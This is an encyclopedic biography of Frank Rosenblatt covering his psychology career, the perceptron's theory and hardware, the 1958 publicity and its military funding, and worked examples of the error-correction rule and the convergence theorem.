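# Frank Rosenblatt: psychologist and inventor of the perceptron

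## Education, career and the computer built for his thesis

Frank Rosenblatt (11 July 1928 – 11 July 1971) was an American psychologist who spent nearly all of his working life at Cornell University and its aeronautical laboratory. He invented the perceptron, an early neural network. Its simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, learn to sort patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. In *Perceptron*, the first book-length study of his life, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) trace the networks behind today's chatbots directly to the perceptron. But in his main book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model" and that engineers were welcome to whatever they found useful in it.

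For decades few people outside the field knew Rosenblatt's name. Danforth (2026), in *A Forgotten Pioneer of AI, Recovered Through Poetry and Biography*, mentions that Rosenblatt died at 43 and that his private life left almost no public record.

### Posts and dates

Rosenblatt grew up in New Rochelle, New York, and in the Bronx, and went to Cornell on a state scholarship.

| Date | Degree or post |
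|---|---|
| 1946 | Leaves the Bronx High School of Science and enters Cornell in Ithaca, New York |
| 1950 | A.B., with a major in social psychology |
| About 1951–52 | Fellow of the U.S. Public Health Service, doing research on schizophrenia |
| About 1955 | Joins the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory (CAL) in Buffalo as a research psychologist; later senior psychologist and head of its cognitive systems section |
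| 1956 | Ph.D. in psychology, Cornell |
| 1959 | Returns to Ithaca as director of the Cognitive Systems Research Program and lecturer in psychology |
| 1966 | Associate professor in the Section of Neurobiology and Behavior |
| 1970 | Field representative for the graduate field of neurobiology and behaviour |
| 1971 | Shares the acting chairmanship of the section until his death in July |

Rosenblatt very probably joined the laboratory in Buffalo in about the summer of 1955, before he finished his doctorate, although short biographies tend to put the move afterward. *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* (Nagy, 2011), a set of slides by a former doctoral student, also lists the laboratory after his student years of 1946 to 1956. But when Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron in the summer issue of the laboratory's magazine, an editors' note said he had already worked there for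 three years. Even if the editors had rounded up from two and a half years, he would have started around the New Year of 1956, before he defended his thesis that February. Dobson and Mosteirin also place him at the laboratory while he was still a graduate student, and he processed some of his thesis data on its computers. His work there was not all about brains, since the editors credited him with contributions to information-processing and weapon-control systems.

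Accounts also disagree about who his adviser was. Some name James J. Gibson, a leading researcher on visual perception. The mistake is understandable, because Gibson taught at Cornell from 1949 until 1972, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Jerome Gibson* (2024), a period that includes all of Rosenblatt's graduate years, and the two men published together. Their 1955 paper, written with the mathematician Paul Olum and funded by the Air Force, modelled how the visual field shifts as a pilot comes in to land. A later graduate student recalled that Rosenblatt had come upon Gibson and Olum working at a blackboard and became an author by helping them with the mathematics.

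His thesis committee, however, consisted of three other psychologists, whom Dobson and Mosteirin name as William Lambert, Julian Hochberg and Robert MacLeod. Lambert held posts in anthropology, psychology and sociology at once. Hochberg, the most junior of the three, studied vision. MacLeod had chaired the department until 1953, and the biographers in one place call him Rosenblatt's adviser. He belonged to the Gestalt school, which holds that people perceive whole figures directly rather than assembling them from parts. Nagy devotes a slide to Gibson but does not call him the adviser. So Gibson was a co-author and senior colleague, while the committee supervised the degree. None of the three had training in computing, which Rosenblatt learned as he went along.

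### The questionnaire and the k-coefficient

Rosenblatt's 210-page thesis, *The k-Coefficient*, was about a new statistical method for analysing many variables at once. It included a psychological study mainly to try out that method.

Rosenblatt wanted to know how childhood experience related to anxiety and personality in adults. He began by approaching a random sample of 300 Cornell undergraduates. He paid participants three dollars each and got 201 replies, 133 from men and 68 from women. The questionnaire had about 600 items on the first twelve years of life, with separate sections on the student's mother, father, siblings and childhood friends. Most items put two opposed statements at either end of a five-point scale, and the student marked the point closest to the truth. One scale, for example, ran from a mother who always found something wrong to one who practically never criticised.

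Rosenblatt acknowledged that the study had an obvious weakness as evidence about families. It relied entirely on what students remembered and chose to report, and no outside observer had checked their answers. The study was still an adequate trial of the statistical technique, which needed only a large body of answers with many variables.

The difficulty was the number of variables. The standard tool was multiple correlation, which measures how well several variables together predict another one. Computing it requires solving a set of simultaneous equations, one for each predicting variable, and the work grows roughly with the cube of their number. Rosenblatt gave an example in which 5 variables take 1,000 steps, 10 take 8,000, 15 take 27,000 and 20 take 64,000. On the same scale, a calculation with 600 variables, one for each item of his questionnaire, would need about 1.7 billion steps,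 far more than the machines of the early 1950s could handle.

His k-coefficient got round this by estimating the strength of a multiple correlation without solving the equations. According to Dobson and Mosteirin, the procedure compared pairs of processed records, arranged the results in a matrix, and derived from the matrix a curve whose lowest point gave the value of k for that group of variables. The quantity computed for each pair was called D². In psychometrics at the time, D² normally meant the sum of the squared differences between two people's scores, so a small D² indicated similar profiles. For example, if one student marks 1, 4 and 5 on three items and another marks 3, 4 and 2, their D² is 4 + 0 + 9 = 13.

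The 201 students form 20,100 possible pairs, but each comparison is simple, and adding an item to the questionnaire adds only one subtraction and one squaring per pair. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of variables, not to its cube. The method could also measure the net effect of a group of independent variables, such as everything about a student's upbringing, on several dependent variables together, whereas the conventional method required a separate correlation for each outcome. However, a single k for a group of variables does not show which of them account for the effect.

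### EPAC

Rosenblatt built a single-purpose computer, the Electronic Profile Analyzing Computer (EPAC), to do the many small, identical calculations his thesis required. He assembled it in Morrill Hall, which then housed Cornell's psychologists, and an alumni magazine of December 1953 carried a photograph of him beside it. An appendix to the thesis sets out the design. For the storage components, he borrowed from ENIAC, the Army's pioneering electronic computer of 1945, so that he could concentrate on the arithmetic circuits.

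EPAC read the pencil marks on the students' answer forms, two forms at a time, and put out the D² value for each pair along with standardised data and some basic statistics. General-purpose computers in Ithaca and Buffalo ran the later stages, including the calculation of k. Dobson and Mosteirin at one point loosely describe EPAC as calculating k-coefficients, but their fuller description makes this division of work clear. EPAC could not run a different program, recognise a pattern or learn anything, and Rosenblatt came to call it an "idiot brain". Its great practical merit was that it belonged to him, at a time when digital computers were rare and expensive and researchers had to share them.

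Nothing in EPAC worked like a nerve cell, so the biographers' view of it as a significant step towards machines that model neurons seems too strong. Its role in Rosenblatt's training is better attested. According to the editors' note of 1958, he learned electronics and computer design largely by building EPAC, and few psychologists of his generation had any such training.

### Why a psychologist turned to brain models

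According to the same note, Rosenblatt's work on schizophrenia first drew him to problems of measurement and data analysis, which he considered fundamental to progress in the study of mental illness. His thesis came out of that interest. He changed direction because he was meanwhile becoming convinced that better measurement would not be enough, and that most of psychology would resist sound theory until somebody had worked out the physical processes behind memory and cognition.

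In the 1958 article, Rosenblatt compared the state of the subject to physics before Newton, with good descriptions and some interesting hypotheses but no agreed principles. He gave three reasons to think this was about to change. Physiologists had learned a great deal about single nerve cells, engineers and mathematicians had become interested in the nervous system, and the mathematics of random processes now offered a way to study a network without knowing its exact wiring.

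Rosenblatt started from the problem of memory. The psychologist Karl Lashley had found evidence that memories are spread through the brain's tissue rather than stored in particular places, and that one region of the cortex can largely take over the functions of another. Rosenblatt recalled that he had been looking for a mechanism to explain this, and soon found that he could not explain how a brain stores things without also explaining how it perceives them. He drew in particular on three earlier bodies of work for parts of his answer.

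The basic component came from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 had described the nerve cell as a logical device that is either on or off. The general form of the idea is the threshold unit, a simplified neuron that switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a set level. If the inputs are x₁, x₂ and so on, each either 0 or 1, and the threshold is θ, the unit is on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

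Each w is a weight, the adjustable strength of the signal on one connection. If a unit has two inputs with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it comes on only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". If the threshold is 0.5 instead, either input is enough to turn it on, so it computes "or". If the threshold is 1.5 but the first weight is 2, the first input alone is enough. A network of such units can learn by changing its weights, which changes what the units respond to.

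McCulloch and Pitts's model had no learning of this sort. A unit fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active, unless a single inhibitory input prevents it, and the structure of the network never changes. They showed that such networks can carry out any operation that can be defined in strict logical terms. But as Rosenblatt pointed out, these networks can hold a memory only as impulses circulating in loops, and lose it once all activity stops. His early papers added a lasting trace, which he called the "value" of a unit. Each time a unit is active, its value increases and its output signal becomes stronger. Value has the same role as weights in later writing.

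In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), Donald Hebb proposed that experience alters a network by linking neurons that are often active together into a "cell assembly", which a sufficiently similar pattern can later activate as a whole. He argued that an animal has to learn even to perceive a square, part by part. This contradicted the Gestalt doctrine of Rosenblatt's teacher MacLeod, whose chair at McGill University Hebb had taken over. Rosenblatt sided with Hebb and admired his theory, but thought it too loosely stated to test and regarded it as a sketch of what a good model might eventually look like. When Nathaniel Rochester and colleagues at IBM filled in the missing details and ran a simulation, the results were inconclusive.

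The third source is Friedrich Hayek, who is best known as an economist but published a work of theoretical psychology, *The Sensory Order*, in 1952. He argued that recognizing any quality in a stimulus is an act of classification, and that an organism acquires this ability as it matures. The 1958 article lists only three references: Hayek's book, Hebb's book and a report by Rosenblatt himself. Penn (2021), in *Inventing Intelligence*, a Cambridge thesis on the origins of artificial intelligence, also connects Rosenblatt's work with Hayek's economics, but Rosenblatt's own acknowledgements concern only the theory of perception.

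Rosenblatt's addition was a statistical way of combining these borrowed ideas, though here too he had predecessors. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark had simulated a randomly connected network that learned, and Rosenblatt later granted that their mechanism for generalising from one pattern to another was essentially the one in his simplest perceptrons. The followers of McCulloch and Pitts usually chose a task and then designed a circuit to perform it. Rosenblatt objected that such circuits often needed more neurons than a brain contains, and wiring so exact that in some of them one wrong connection would stop the circuit working. He preferred to set general rules, let chance determine the individual connections, and study what the resulting networks had in common. He called this the "genotypic" approach, because genes also seem to specify rules of growth rather than a finished wiring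 diagram.

N. S. Sutherland had made a serious objection to Hebb that also applies here. If each brain produces the same behaviour through different circuits, no detailed model of the circuits can predict behaviour. Rosenblatt replied with an analogy to statistical mechanics, where a gas follows dependable laws even though its molecules move in a disorderly way. This answers the objection only for behaviour that depends on the overall statistics of the network. Rosenblatt conceded that real brains must mix chance connections with precisely specified ones, and wrote that how much of each was an open question.

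## The first perceptron and Rosenblatt's public claims, 1957–1958

Rosenblatt first described the perceptron in January 1957, in an internal report of the Buffalo laboratory that Nagy lists as *The Perceptron, A Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton*. The initials of the subtitle gave Project PARA its name. The project had been running inside the laboratory for more than a year when the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the U.S. Navy, began to support it in July 1957. A long technical report followed in January 1958 and led to two articles that year. The article in the laboratory's magazine, *Research Trends*, was for general readers, while *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), in the November issue of *Psychological Review*, was a mathematical paper for psychologists.

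### From retina to response

The perceptron in these papers has three kinds of unit. The sensory units, or S-units, form a grid that Rosenblatt called a retina. Each is on when light falls on it and off otherwise.

The association units, or A-units, are threshold units. Each one receives signals from a few S-units chosen at random from anywhere on the retina. Some of these connections excite the A-unit and others inhibit it, but the wiring never changes. An A-unit therefore responds to an arbitrary scatter of points rather than to a feature a person could name, such as a corner or an edge. Any figure on the retina turns on some fraction of the A-units. Rosenblatt also described an optional layer between the S-units and A-units, with more orderly wiring that would make the system sensitive to outlines.

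The response units, or R-units, give the answer. Each takes signals from its own group of A-units, called its source set. In the simplest case there are two possible responses, say 1 for "square" and 0 for "circle". The one that gets the stronger total signal switches on and suppresses the other. In the *Psychological Review* version, it also silences the A-units outside its source set, while in the *Research Trends* version it instead boosts the A-units in its source set.

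Learning happens in the A-units of the winning side. Active A-units gain value, which strengthens their signals. Because the winner has silenced or outpaced the other source set, most or all of the gain goes to A-units that support the response just given, and the same figure is then more likely to produce the same response again. Rosenblatt analysed three versions of this rule:

- In the alpha system, an active unit gains a fixed amount and keeps it.
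- In the beta system, each source set gains value at a constant total rate, and the active units share it.
- In the gamma system, active units gain at the expense of inactive ones, as if cells were competing for nutrients, so the total never changes.

To train the perceptron, the experimenter showed it a figure and forced the desired response. The active units gained as much value when the perceptron would have answered correctly by itself as when it would have answered wrongly. The later error-correction rule changes the weights only after a mistake. Rosenblatt also described a variant with reward and punishment, in which active units could lose value as well as gain it, and he expected that variant to learn by trial and error.

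### Squares and circles

In *Research Trends*, Rosenblatt used the example of telling squares from circles when both could appear anywhere on the retina and the squares could be at any angle. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the rule can work. Suppose each source set has 100 A-units, any figure activates 30 of them, and two squares share 12 active units on average, while a square and a circle share 6. The experimenter shows one square and forces response 1, which adds one unit of value to 30 A-units in the first source set. Then he shows one circle and forces response 0, which does the same for 30 A-units in the second.

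Rosenblatt then shows the first square again. All 30 active units in the first source set carry extra value, but in the second only the 6 that also responded to the circle do, so response 1 wins by 30 to 6. A square the perceptron has never seen is a harder test. It activates about 12 units with extra value in the first set and 6 in the second, so response 1 still wins, but by less. These numbers are averages, and after only one training example of each shape, a new square could easily be misclassified by chance. Rosenblatt therefore proposed showing 100 to 200 examples of each.

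Rosenblatt predicted that a perceptron with 100 A-units in each source set, trained on 100 figures of each kind, would reach an accuracy of 0.92 on figures from the training series and 0.85 on new ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. As training continued without limit, accuracy would fall on familiar figures and rise on new ones, with both approaching 0.887.

The formula in *Psychological Review* explains why they meet. If n is the number of training figures of each kind, the chance of a correct answer depends almost entirely on

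Z = (c₁n + c₂) / √(c₃n² + c₄n)

and is close to the area under the normal curve to the left of Z. The term c₁n is the help a test figure gets from other members of its class, and it grows with every example. The term c₂ is the extra help a figure gets from having been in the training series itself. It is a fixed amount for a familiar figure and zero for a new one. The denominator measures random variation. As n grows, c₂ becomes negligible beside c₁n, and Z approaches c₁/√c₃ in both cases.

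The three published accuracies imply that having seen the exact figure before helped about as much as seeing 35 other examples of its kind. This advantage matters with 100 examples but hardly at all with 10,000. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the same formula gives an accuracy of about 0.89 for familiar figures and 0.88 for new ones.

More training cannot raise the accuracy above 0.887, because some of the error comes from the wiring. With only 100 randomly connected units on each side, some squares will happen to share more active units with circles than they should. Adding A-units averages out these chance overlaps, and Rosenblatt expected errors on this task to be negligible with several thousand of them.

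The result holds only if members of the same class share more active A-units than expected by chance, and members of different classes share fewer. If the figures are random dots with arbitrary labels, the perceptron can memorise some of them, but it does no better than chance on new ones, and its accuracy on the old ones falls towards chance as their number grows. In the simple version, figures are similar if they cover the same part of the retina. The perceptron recognises a new square largely because it was trained on others in nearly the same place, and it forms no general concept of a square.

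Rosenblatt thought the paper's main achievement was predicting a learning curve from just six physical quantities: the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections to each A-unit, its threshold, the proportion of responses it connects to, and the total numbers of A-units and R-units. Earlier theories of learning fitted their constants to behaviour and could accommodate almost any result, whereas experiments could disprove his. His theory also provided the distributed memory he had been looking for since reading Lashley, because removing some of the A-units would slightly weaken every association but eliminate none. However, nobody had found anything in a nerve cell that corresponded to "value", and he thought it would be very hard to detect.

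Rosenblatt also described what the perceptron could not do. It could learn to name the colour of an object on the left and the shape of one on the right. But an instruction such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too hard for it, because the answer depends on a relation between two things. Rosenblatt compared it in this respect to patients with brain damage, and thought that handling relations would require a system built on a more advanced principle.

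### The claim that it could learn untrained

The boldest claim in *Research Trends* was about a perceptron with no teacher. Without a teacher, the version described so far reinforces whatever response it happens to give and ends up giving the same response to everything. Rosenblatt reported a new proof that if the values instead decay at a rate proportional to their size, the perceptron will sort the contents of "any arbitrary environment" into classes that tend to be meaningful. He called it the first non-biological system known to be capable of this, and said a working model would be ready within the next year. In *Psychological Review* he added that simulations had already shown the effect.

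Rosenblatt took most of this back in his later work. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, he described simulations in which a perceptron without a teacher saw twenty horizontal and twenty vertical bars in random order. A gamma system without decay did form two stable classes, but it grouped the bars by position rather than orientation, with ten neighbouring horizontal bars and ten neighbouring vertical ones in each class.

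A second version did separate horizontal from vertical. Its values decayed, it reinforced only one of the two responses, and it subtracted a small constant from every connection. The separation occurred even with the decay set to zero, so decay, the key to the 1958 theorem, only made it faster. Rosenblatt judged the design too contrived to be biologically plausible. It also failed when members of different classes overlapped in the usual way, and it could not learn by itself to tell single bars from double ones. He now looked to networks with more layers, or with connections among the A-units, to form useful classes spontaneously.

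Doubts about the mathematics had surfaced much earlier. In December 1958 the British mathematician Good gave a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), in which he passed on two colleagues' report of a symposium in England the month before. Rosenblatt had apparently told the audience that his new mathematical work replaced the old, and that the new work was wrong too. Good concluded that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. This account is second-hand, but Rosenblatt himself later admitted that his preliminary reports had lacked rigour.

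### The demonstration of July 1958

The Navy presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington on 7 July 1958. No perceptron machine existed yet. The reporters saw a program on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a general-purpose computer, which worked through the simulated units one at a time. The machine was later built in Buffalo, and its manual, *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* by Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), is dated February 1960.

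The program had to distinguish cards with squares marked on the left from cards with squares on the right. The *New York Times* of 8 July, which printed a news agency's account, reported that the program made no distinction for the first fifty trials and then began to print a different letter for each side. *First artificial neural network*, by Guinness World Records, describes dots instead of squares and adds that the trainers told the computer which side each mark was on. If so, the demonstration showed learning with a teacher and did not test the claim about untrained perceptrons.

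Telling left from right was also an easy problem, because marks on the left and marks on the right activate entirely different S-units, so the two classes overlap far less than squares and circles do. Good complained that the autumn publications made it hard to find out what the experiments had achieved. He noted that a perceptron could apparently tell left from right, and that there was "a rumour" that it could tell squares from circles. Rosenblatt wrote in both 1958 articles that simulations had confirmed his main predictions, but he left the detailed results for later.

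The most famous claims about the perceptron come from the *Times* story. It reported that the Navy expected a machine able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to the story, Rosenblatt called the perceptron the first device to think as the human brain does. He said it would make mistakes at first and grow wiser with experience, and that perceptrons might go to the planets as mechanical explorers. The story also included an unattributed prediction that later models would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly.

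Later retellings separate the Navy's claims about consciousness from Rosenblatt's more cleanly than the *Times* story does. The *Times* also reported Rosenblatt as saying that it would be possible in principle to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. He presented this as a possibility, whereas the Navy said it expected it. Dobson and Mosteirin rework phrases from the story into a poem that merges the two voices, so the poem cannot be used to establish who said what.

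### His predictions and his cautions

In his own article in *Research Trends*, Rosenblatt ordered his predictions by how far off they seemed. He wrote that a perceptron could, in principle, read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He placed automatic translation of speech one stage beyond what then seemed attainable, and said it might require coupling the perceptron to an ordinary computer to handle grammar. He considered it a definite possibility that such a system would search libraries and prepare abstracts for scientists. He thought automatic pilots and landing systems were more distant, and put furthest off a robot spacecraft passenger that could describe and classify places no one had seen.

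Immediately after this list, Rosenblatt wrote that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that the theory was in its infancy. A-units would have to cost a few hundredths as much as units built from conventional parts, and laboratory models still had to be tested on speech and human faces. He expected no practical applications in the immediate future, and left open whether the next stage would take two years or ten.

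He said much the same to *The New Yorker*, which interviewed him for its issue of 6 December 1958. He conceded that the perceptron had no practical use yet. "In these matters, you know, use follows invention," he said, in a passage that Dobson and Mosteirin reprint. He told the magazine that a perceptron could tell a dog from a cat but not whether the dog was to the left or right of the cat, the same limit he had described to psychologists. When the interviewers asked what the machine could not do, he threw up his hands and answered, "Love. Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short."

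Neural networks now do most of the things on his list. By 2020 they could recognise speech, caption photographs and translate between languages at a high level (Sejnowski, 2020, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence*). By 2026 language models could also search the literature and write abstracts of it. These networks have many layers of adjustable weights, whereas the perceptron of 1958 could adjust only the signals from its A-units to its responses. So Rosenblatt was largely right about what learning networks would do, but much too optimistic about what his first design could do.

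Rosenblatt's public comments were about whether machines could think and what that would reveal about brains. In 1960 he told a questioner that he wanted to find out how far it was feasible to duplicate human learning, and that he could not yet say whether a better way of learning existed. His two 1958 articles, his remarks to *The New Yorker* and the preface to his 1962 book contain no warning that intelligent machines might be dangerous. Good raised that possibility at the time, in the lecture that discussed the perceptron. He argued that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give such machines the aim of serving people.

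### Did he oversell it?

Some scientists thought the publicity went far beyond the results. When Good listed Rosenblatt's main contributions, he put first that Rosenblatt had chosen a good name and "obtained a lot of publicity for the idea", which had brought in money. He also credited Rosenblatt with thinking seriously about artificial neurons and showing mathematicians a subject worth their time.

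Rosenblatt replied in his March 1961 preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*. He acknowledged a controversy going back to 1957 and gave three reasons for it. He conceded that the mathematics in the early reports was weak. He also blamed the popular press, which he said had handled the 1958 announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma newspaper headline about the Navy designing a Frankenstein monster. The third reason, which he considered perhaps the most important, was that critics had mistaken his brain model for an invention for recognising patterns.

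Rosenblatt's complaint about the headlines is fair, but his preface omits his own part in the exaggeration. The *Times* reported that the Navy promised a mechanism that would identify its surroundings without human training or control. Rosenblatt opened his *Research Trends* article with almost the same words, announcing a machine capable of "perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control". That promise rested on the theorem about decaying values, which did not hold up. His *Psychological Review* paper supports his point about brain models well, since its whole argument is about theories of learning. The *Research Trends* article supports it less well, since it was titled "The Design of an Intelligent Automaton" and had a section on applications. On this evidence, he did oversell the perceptron in 1958, mainly by presenting an unverified theorem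 as settled, though he was more careful about dates and practical uses than the coverage suggested.

### Who paid, and what the military wanted

ONR was the main sponsor throughout, supporting the Buffalo project from July 1957 and Rosenblatt's programme in Ithaca from September 1959. According to Good, the grant that followed the publicity was $100,000, and the *Times* reported that the first machine was expected to cost the same amount. Sejnowski puts the Navy's grant for the machine at about a million dollars in today's money, which is roughly equivalent to $100,000 in 1958.

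Other agencies paid for particular parts of the work. Rosenblatt thanked the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, for help with the Mark I, and the Atomic Energy Commission for computer time at New York University. The Institute for Defense Analyses added a $10,000 contract in 1959. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was also contributing by the time *Collected Technical Papers*, a volume of reports edited by Rosenblatt (1963), appeared.

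The military use that attracted the most work was photo-interpretation, which meant finding ships, aircraft and other targets in aerial photographs. Analysts did this by eye. The task seemed to suit the perceptron, because Rosenblatt had said it could learn to distinguish types of aircraft. In 1960 his colleague Albert Murray wrote a study for the Buffalo laboratory on how perceptrons might be applied to photo-interpretation, and Dobson and Mosteirin reproduce his design for a pair of them working side by side. From 1963 to 1966 the CIA's National Photographic Interpretation Center had a secret programme to turn the perceptron into a practical tool for its photo-interpreters.

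## The perceptron machines, the proofs and Minsky and Papert's criticism

### The Mark I

The Buffalo laboratory showed the press a working perceptron machine, the Mark I, on 23 June 1960, according to SNAC's archive entry *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*. Charles Wightman and Francis Martin had done most of the engineering. John Hay ran the experiments and wrote the operators' manual with two colleagues.

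The machine had 400 S-units, 512 A-units and 8 R-units. The S-units were light-sensitive resistors in a 20 by 20 grid, which sat where the film would go in a large camera. Each S-unit was either on or off, so the machine could not register shades of grey. Wires on plugboards joined the S-units to the A-units, and an IBM 704 printed a random wiring list with one page for each A-unit. When all 512 A-units were in use, each could have at most 30 connections from the S-units, 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory.

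The machine's memory was mechanical. Each A-unit had a potentiometer, a variable resistor like a volume knob, whose position set the voltage that the unit sent to its R-unit when active. This voltage was the unit's weight and could range from −11 to +11 volts. A small electric motor changed the weight by turning the knob. At full power the knob moved about a sixteenth of a turn per minute, and erasing everything the machine had learned took about twenty minutes.

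Hay and colleagues describe how an operator trained the machine by error correction. The operator showed it a pattern, let it respond, and flipped a switch for each R-unit that had answered wrongly. This sent current to the motors of the active A-units and pushed their weights in the opposite direction. The operator checked the response every few seconds and stopped when it was right. In their manual, Hay and colleagues also cover the forced training of 1958, but they rate error correction as generally better. For long experiments with forced training, a slide projector replaced the operator. A hole punched in each slide let a spot of light fall on the top row of the retina, which set the R-units to the correct answer.

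### What the machine learned

In *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, Murray (1961) reported a series of tests that he had designed and run with substantial help from Hay. In each test the machine learned to respond to one kind of pattern, the target, and to ignore the rest. Patterns could appear anywhere on the retina but were always upright.

| Target | Targets detected | False alarms |
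|---|---|---|
| Letter X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross, among other shapes and textures | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Circle, among other shapes and textures | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 |
| Ship silhouette against a cluttered background | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Aircraft inside a revetment (a protective bank) | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

The letter test went badly. The machine misclassified every E and every O as an X, but only one K in ten, although a K looks more like an X to a person. One would expect this from a device that compares patterns by the points they cover rather than by their strokes.

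Murray found two ways to reduce the false alarms. One was to show each pattern in four positions and combine the answers, which cut the rate for the cross from 27% to 3%. The other was to train the machine on some non-targets as well. With both methods, the machine detected all six crosses in a small test and raised no false alarms. But it missed 40% of the crosses when two patterns appeared at once. Murray thought more rounds of training would fix this.

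The ship and aircraft results look impressive for 1961, but they came from very small samples, and the machine was never shown real aerial photographs. Its retina would have turned them into what Murray called an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots, so he traced the outlines of objects and filled them in.

Nagy points out that commercial machines had already been reading printed letters for several years, and says that the Mark I mattered because it learned to do so from its mistakes.

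### The error-correction rule

In modern notation, the rule is

new weights = old weights + (target − output) × input

The output is 1 if the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds 0, and 0 otherwise. If the output matches the target, the difference between them is zero and the weights don't change. If the output is 0 and should be 1, the rule adds each input to its weight. If the output is 1 and should be 0, the rule subtracts each input from its weight. Rosenblatt's book uses responses of +1 and −1, but the principle is the same.

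Take the task of learning "or", where the output should be 1 if at least one of two inputs is on. A third input that is always 1 does the job of an adjustable threshold, and its weight comes first in what follows. The weights start at (0, 0, 0), and the trainer goes repeatedly through the cases 00, 01, 10 and 11. The perceptron makes four mistakes:

| Round | Case | Weighted sum | Output | Target | New weights |
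|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 1) |

With weights of (0, 1, 1), all four answers are right and learning stops.

No amount of training will teach the same unit "exclusive-or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one input is on. If b is the weight of the constant input, the four cases require

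- 00: b ≤ 0
- 01: b + w₂ > 0
- 10: b + w₁ > 0
- 11: b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for 01 and 10 gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0. Adding those for 00 and 11 gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. They cannot both be true, so no such weights exist.

An extra A-unit that comes on only when both inputs are on solves the problem. If its weight is −2 and the other weights stay at (0, 1, 1), the sums for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as required. The rule can also find working weights without the trainer supplying them. Starting from zero with the extra unit in place, it makes 16 corrections and arrives at (0, 1, 1, −3).

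### Two theorems

Rosenblatt proved general versions of both points in *Principles of Neurodynamics*. In Theorem 1 he showed that for any retina of on-off points, some perceptron with a single layer of A-units has a solution for every possible classification of the patterns. He constructed such a perceptron with an A-unit for every possible pattern. Each A-unit has excitatory connections from the points that are on in its pattern, inhibitory connections from the points that are off, and a threshold so high that only an exact match activates it. Its weight is +1 or −1, depending on the class of its pattern.

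This perceptron is a lookup table. It could not generalise to any pattern it had not been taught, and on the Mark I's retina it would need 2⁴⁰⁰ A-units, or about 10¹²⁰. Rosenblatt called the construction uneconomical and of little practical interest. He also proved that if there are more patterns than A-units, some classification of them is impossible. He noted that a system without A-units, in which the S-units feed the R-unit directly, cannot represent every classification, but he left the proof to the reader. The simplest classification such a system cannot represent is exclusive-or.

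Under Theorem 4, the convergence theorem, if a solution exists for a given perceptron and every pattern keeps coming back, error correction will find a solution after a finite number of corrections. The starting weights and the order of the patterns do not matter. The 1958 training rule had no such guarantee, and Rosenblatt had predicted that its accuracy on familiar figures would decline with long training.

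A simplified proof is short. For each pattern with a target of 0, reverse the signs of its inputs, so that the correct sum is always positive. Suppose that some set of weights w* gives every pattern a sum of at least δ, where δ is greater than 0. Each correction then increases the product w·w* by at least δ. It also increases the squared length of w by at most M, the largest squared length of any input, because the rule only makes a correction when w gives that input a sum of zero or less. After N corrections from zero, therefore,

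Nδ ≤ w·w* ≤ |w| |w*| ≤ √(NM) |w*|

and so N ≤ M|w*|²/δ². For "or", the weights (−1, 2, 2) give δ = 1, |w*|² = 9 and M = 3. The theorem thus allows at most 27 corrections, and training in fact took four. If no solution exists, the corrections never stop.

Rosenblatt published a first proof in 1960 but later acknowledged that it was not rigorous. H. D. Block, a mathematician at Cornell, and R. D. Joseph were among those who repaired it. Rosenblatt wrote that the two had contributed enough to deserve co-authorship of several chapters, and thanked them for spending weeks checking his mathematics.

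Block also worked on the perceptron's poor ability to recognize similarity. *Analysis of a Four-Layer Series-Coupled Perceptron. II* (Block, Knight and Rosenblatt, 1962) describes a perceptron with a second layer of A-units that learns without a teacher from the order in which patterns appear. If one pattern regularly follows another, the connections between the units they activate grow stronger. Under certain conditions, every member of a class eventually activates all the second-layer units that any member initially activated. The trainer then needs to correct the perceptron on only one example from each class.

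The conditions are demanding. For a class of K patterns, the chance that the next pattern belongs to the same class must be greater than K/(K + 1), which is about 91% for ten patterns. Different patterns must also share few A-units. Still, the result explained precisely how a network could form classes by itself, which Rosenblatt had failed to do with his 1958 theorem about untrained perceptrons.

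### What "back-propagating" meant in 1962

In all these systems an error changed only the weights leading to the R-units. Rosenblatt also wanted to train the connections from the S-units to the A-units. This was difficult because the trainer knows the correct output for each R-unit but not for each A-unit.

His "back-propagating error-correction procedure" assigned errors to A-units partly by chance. If an active A-unit was pushing an R-unit towards the wrong answer, the procedure marked it, with some probability, to be turned off. If an inactive A-unit would have helped, the procedure marked it, with a lower probability, to be turned on. Other inactive units had a still lower probability of being marked. The ordinary rule then adjusted the connections leading into the marked units.

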